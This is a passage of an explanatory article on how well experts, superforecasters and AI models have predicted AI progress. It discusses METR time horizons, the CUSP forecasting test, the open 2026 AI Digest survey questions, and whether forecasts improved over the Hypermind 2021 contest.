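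Their longer forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert did not expect an 80% time horizon of 8 hours until 2030. Growing from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, roughly as many as the experts expected in the last eight months of 2026. So they predicted that the next 1.2 doublings would take at least three years. A few may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many didn't compare their answers to the two questions.

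The year-end question is still open because a new record could be set as late as 31 December. The final answer will probably be well above 3.5 hours, since METR found in its November update that the length of tasks AI can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

Panel medians can also hide large disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median 2030 forecast for the hard section of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%.

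### How AI models predicted AI progress

AI models have made the same kind of mistake as people. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUSP, a test built from 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. About a quarter of the advances concern AI, including new records on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. Six models had to predict whether, how and when advances would happen.

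All six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from 4 months for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and it was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, the newest of the six. On yes/no questions, the models were right about half the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time.

They were better at dating AI advances than advances in most other fields. Wu and colleagues scored each date as e^(−0.1 × error in months), so an exact date scores 1. The average was 0.48 for AI, the score for an error of about 7 months, and 0.20 for chemistry, the score for an error of about 16 months.

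One question asked models to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld, would reach 83%, given that it was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May 2026, earlier than every model predicted. A straight line from 72.6% at the end of 2025 through the April score would also have been slightly late, reaching 83% in June, if those scores are comparable.

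The choice of questions probably makes the models look more pessimistic than they are. Nearly all the dated questions describe advances published by March 2026. If a model forecasts that an advance could come at any time between 2025 and 2029, its median will be too late for every such advance that arrives early, and the ones that take until 2029 are not in the test to balance this out. The OSWorld question avoids this problem because the researchers wrote it before anyone knew the answer, but it is only one example.

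On 100 of the AI advances, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, against the model's 52.5%, and predicted dates more accurately. The researchers asked them to skip anything they recognized, but some may have half-remembered the news. GPT-4o is also an old model. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by July 2026 the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on general questions. Those systems search for information and combine several models' answers, whereas the main CUSP results come from single models without web access. When Wu and colleagues let the models search for material from before each model's training cutoff, their forecasts improved but still had large errors.

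### Where the 2026 survey stands

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed their 2026 survey in January, but the questions cover the period up to 31 December 2026, so as of early December none of the year-end questions has a final answer.

The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 at the start of the year. Cotra predicted 169, almost exactly what the recent growth rate she cited, 15.5 points a year, would give. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra shared the lead in November, but a model released in the last days of December could still change the answer, as Minerva did for MATH in 2022.

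The time horizon question is about their doubling time during 2026. So far, progress looks faster than many people expected. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the *AI 2027* forecasters expected. METR's figure of 3.6 months also suggests faster progress, although it isn't limited to 2026. Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, but had already called that too low in March.

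The question about how much AI speeds up programmers may be the hardest to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest the speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but one of the update's forecasters put the true figure at about 2 times.

Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized December revenue of $110 billion, up from $30.5 billion a year earlier, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Nobody can check this forecast until December ends. After missing badly the year before, she allowed for a much wider range of outcomes.

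### Whether forecasters have improved

Forecasts seem to have clearly improved between the 2021 contest and the 2025 survey. In 2021, forecasters gave almost no chance to the MATH score that a model reached ten months later. In the survey, most median forecasts were close to the actual results, and the errors were in both directions. Forecasters may have learned from Minerva and GPT-4 that scores can rise very quickly.

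But the difference in the medians comes almost entirely from MATH. The Hypermind forecasts for 2022 missed by an average of 13.5 points across the four benchmarks, compared with 10.1 for the survey's medians across the four that use percentages. Without MATH, the Hypermind average falls to 5.5. That figure overstates the 2021 forecasters' skill, because the two image and video benchmarks moved slowly and were easier to predict. Still, their 10-point miss on MMLU, which looked disastrous at the time, was smaller than the survey's misses on OSWorld and Cybench.

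The clearer change is that forecasters gave wider ranges. The MMLU result was 10 points off the Hypermind forecast and fell far outside its range, whereas 70% of the survey's intervals for Cybench contained the result even though it was 20 points above the median forecast. Wider ranges are an improvement, because readers can see from them that a large surprise is possible. Some of the change may come from the software, since Hypermind limited the width of some forecasts and AI Digest let people enter any range they liked.

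The survey's respondents were also different people from the Hypermind forecasters. They followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it, and most expected very fast progress. Such a group will tend to do well in a year of fast progress, even if its members are no better at forecasting. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the more cautious group was probably still optimistic by most people's standards, since 90% of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2040.

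The 2026 expert panel is a useful check because its members weren't recruited from AI Digest's readers. Their medians for the 80% time horizon were too cautious again, four years after Minerva. This is only one question, about a measure whose growth had recently sped up, but it is some evidence that forecasters in general still underestimate AI. The survey's medians were probably good more because of who answered and luck on a few related questions than because forecasters had become lastingly better.
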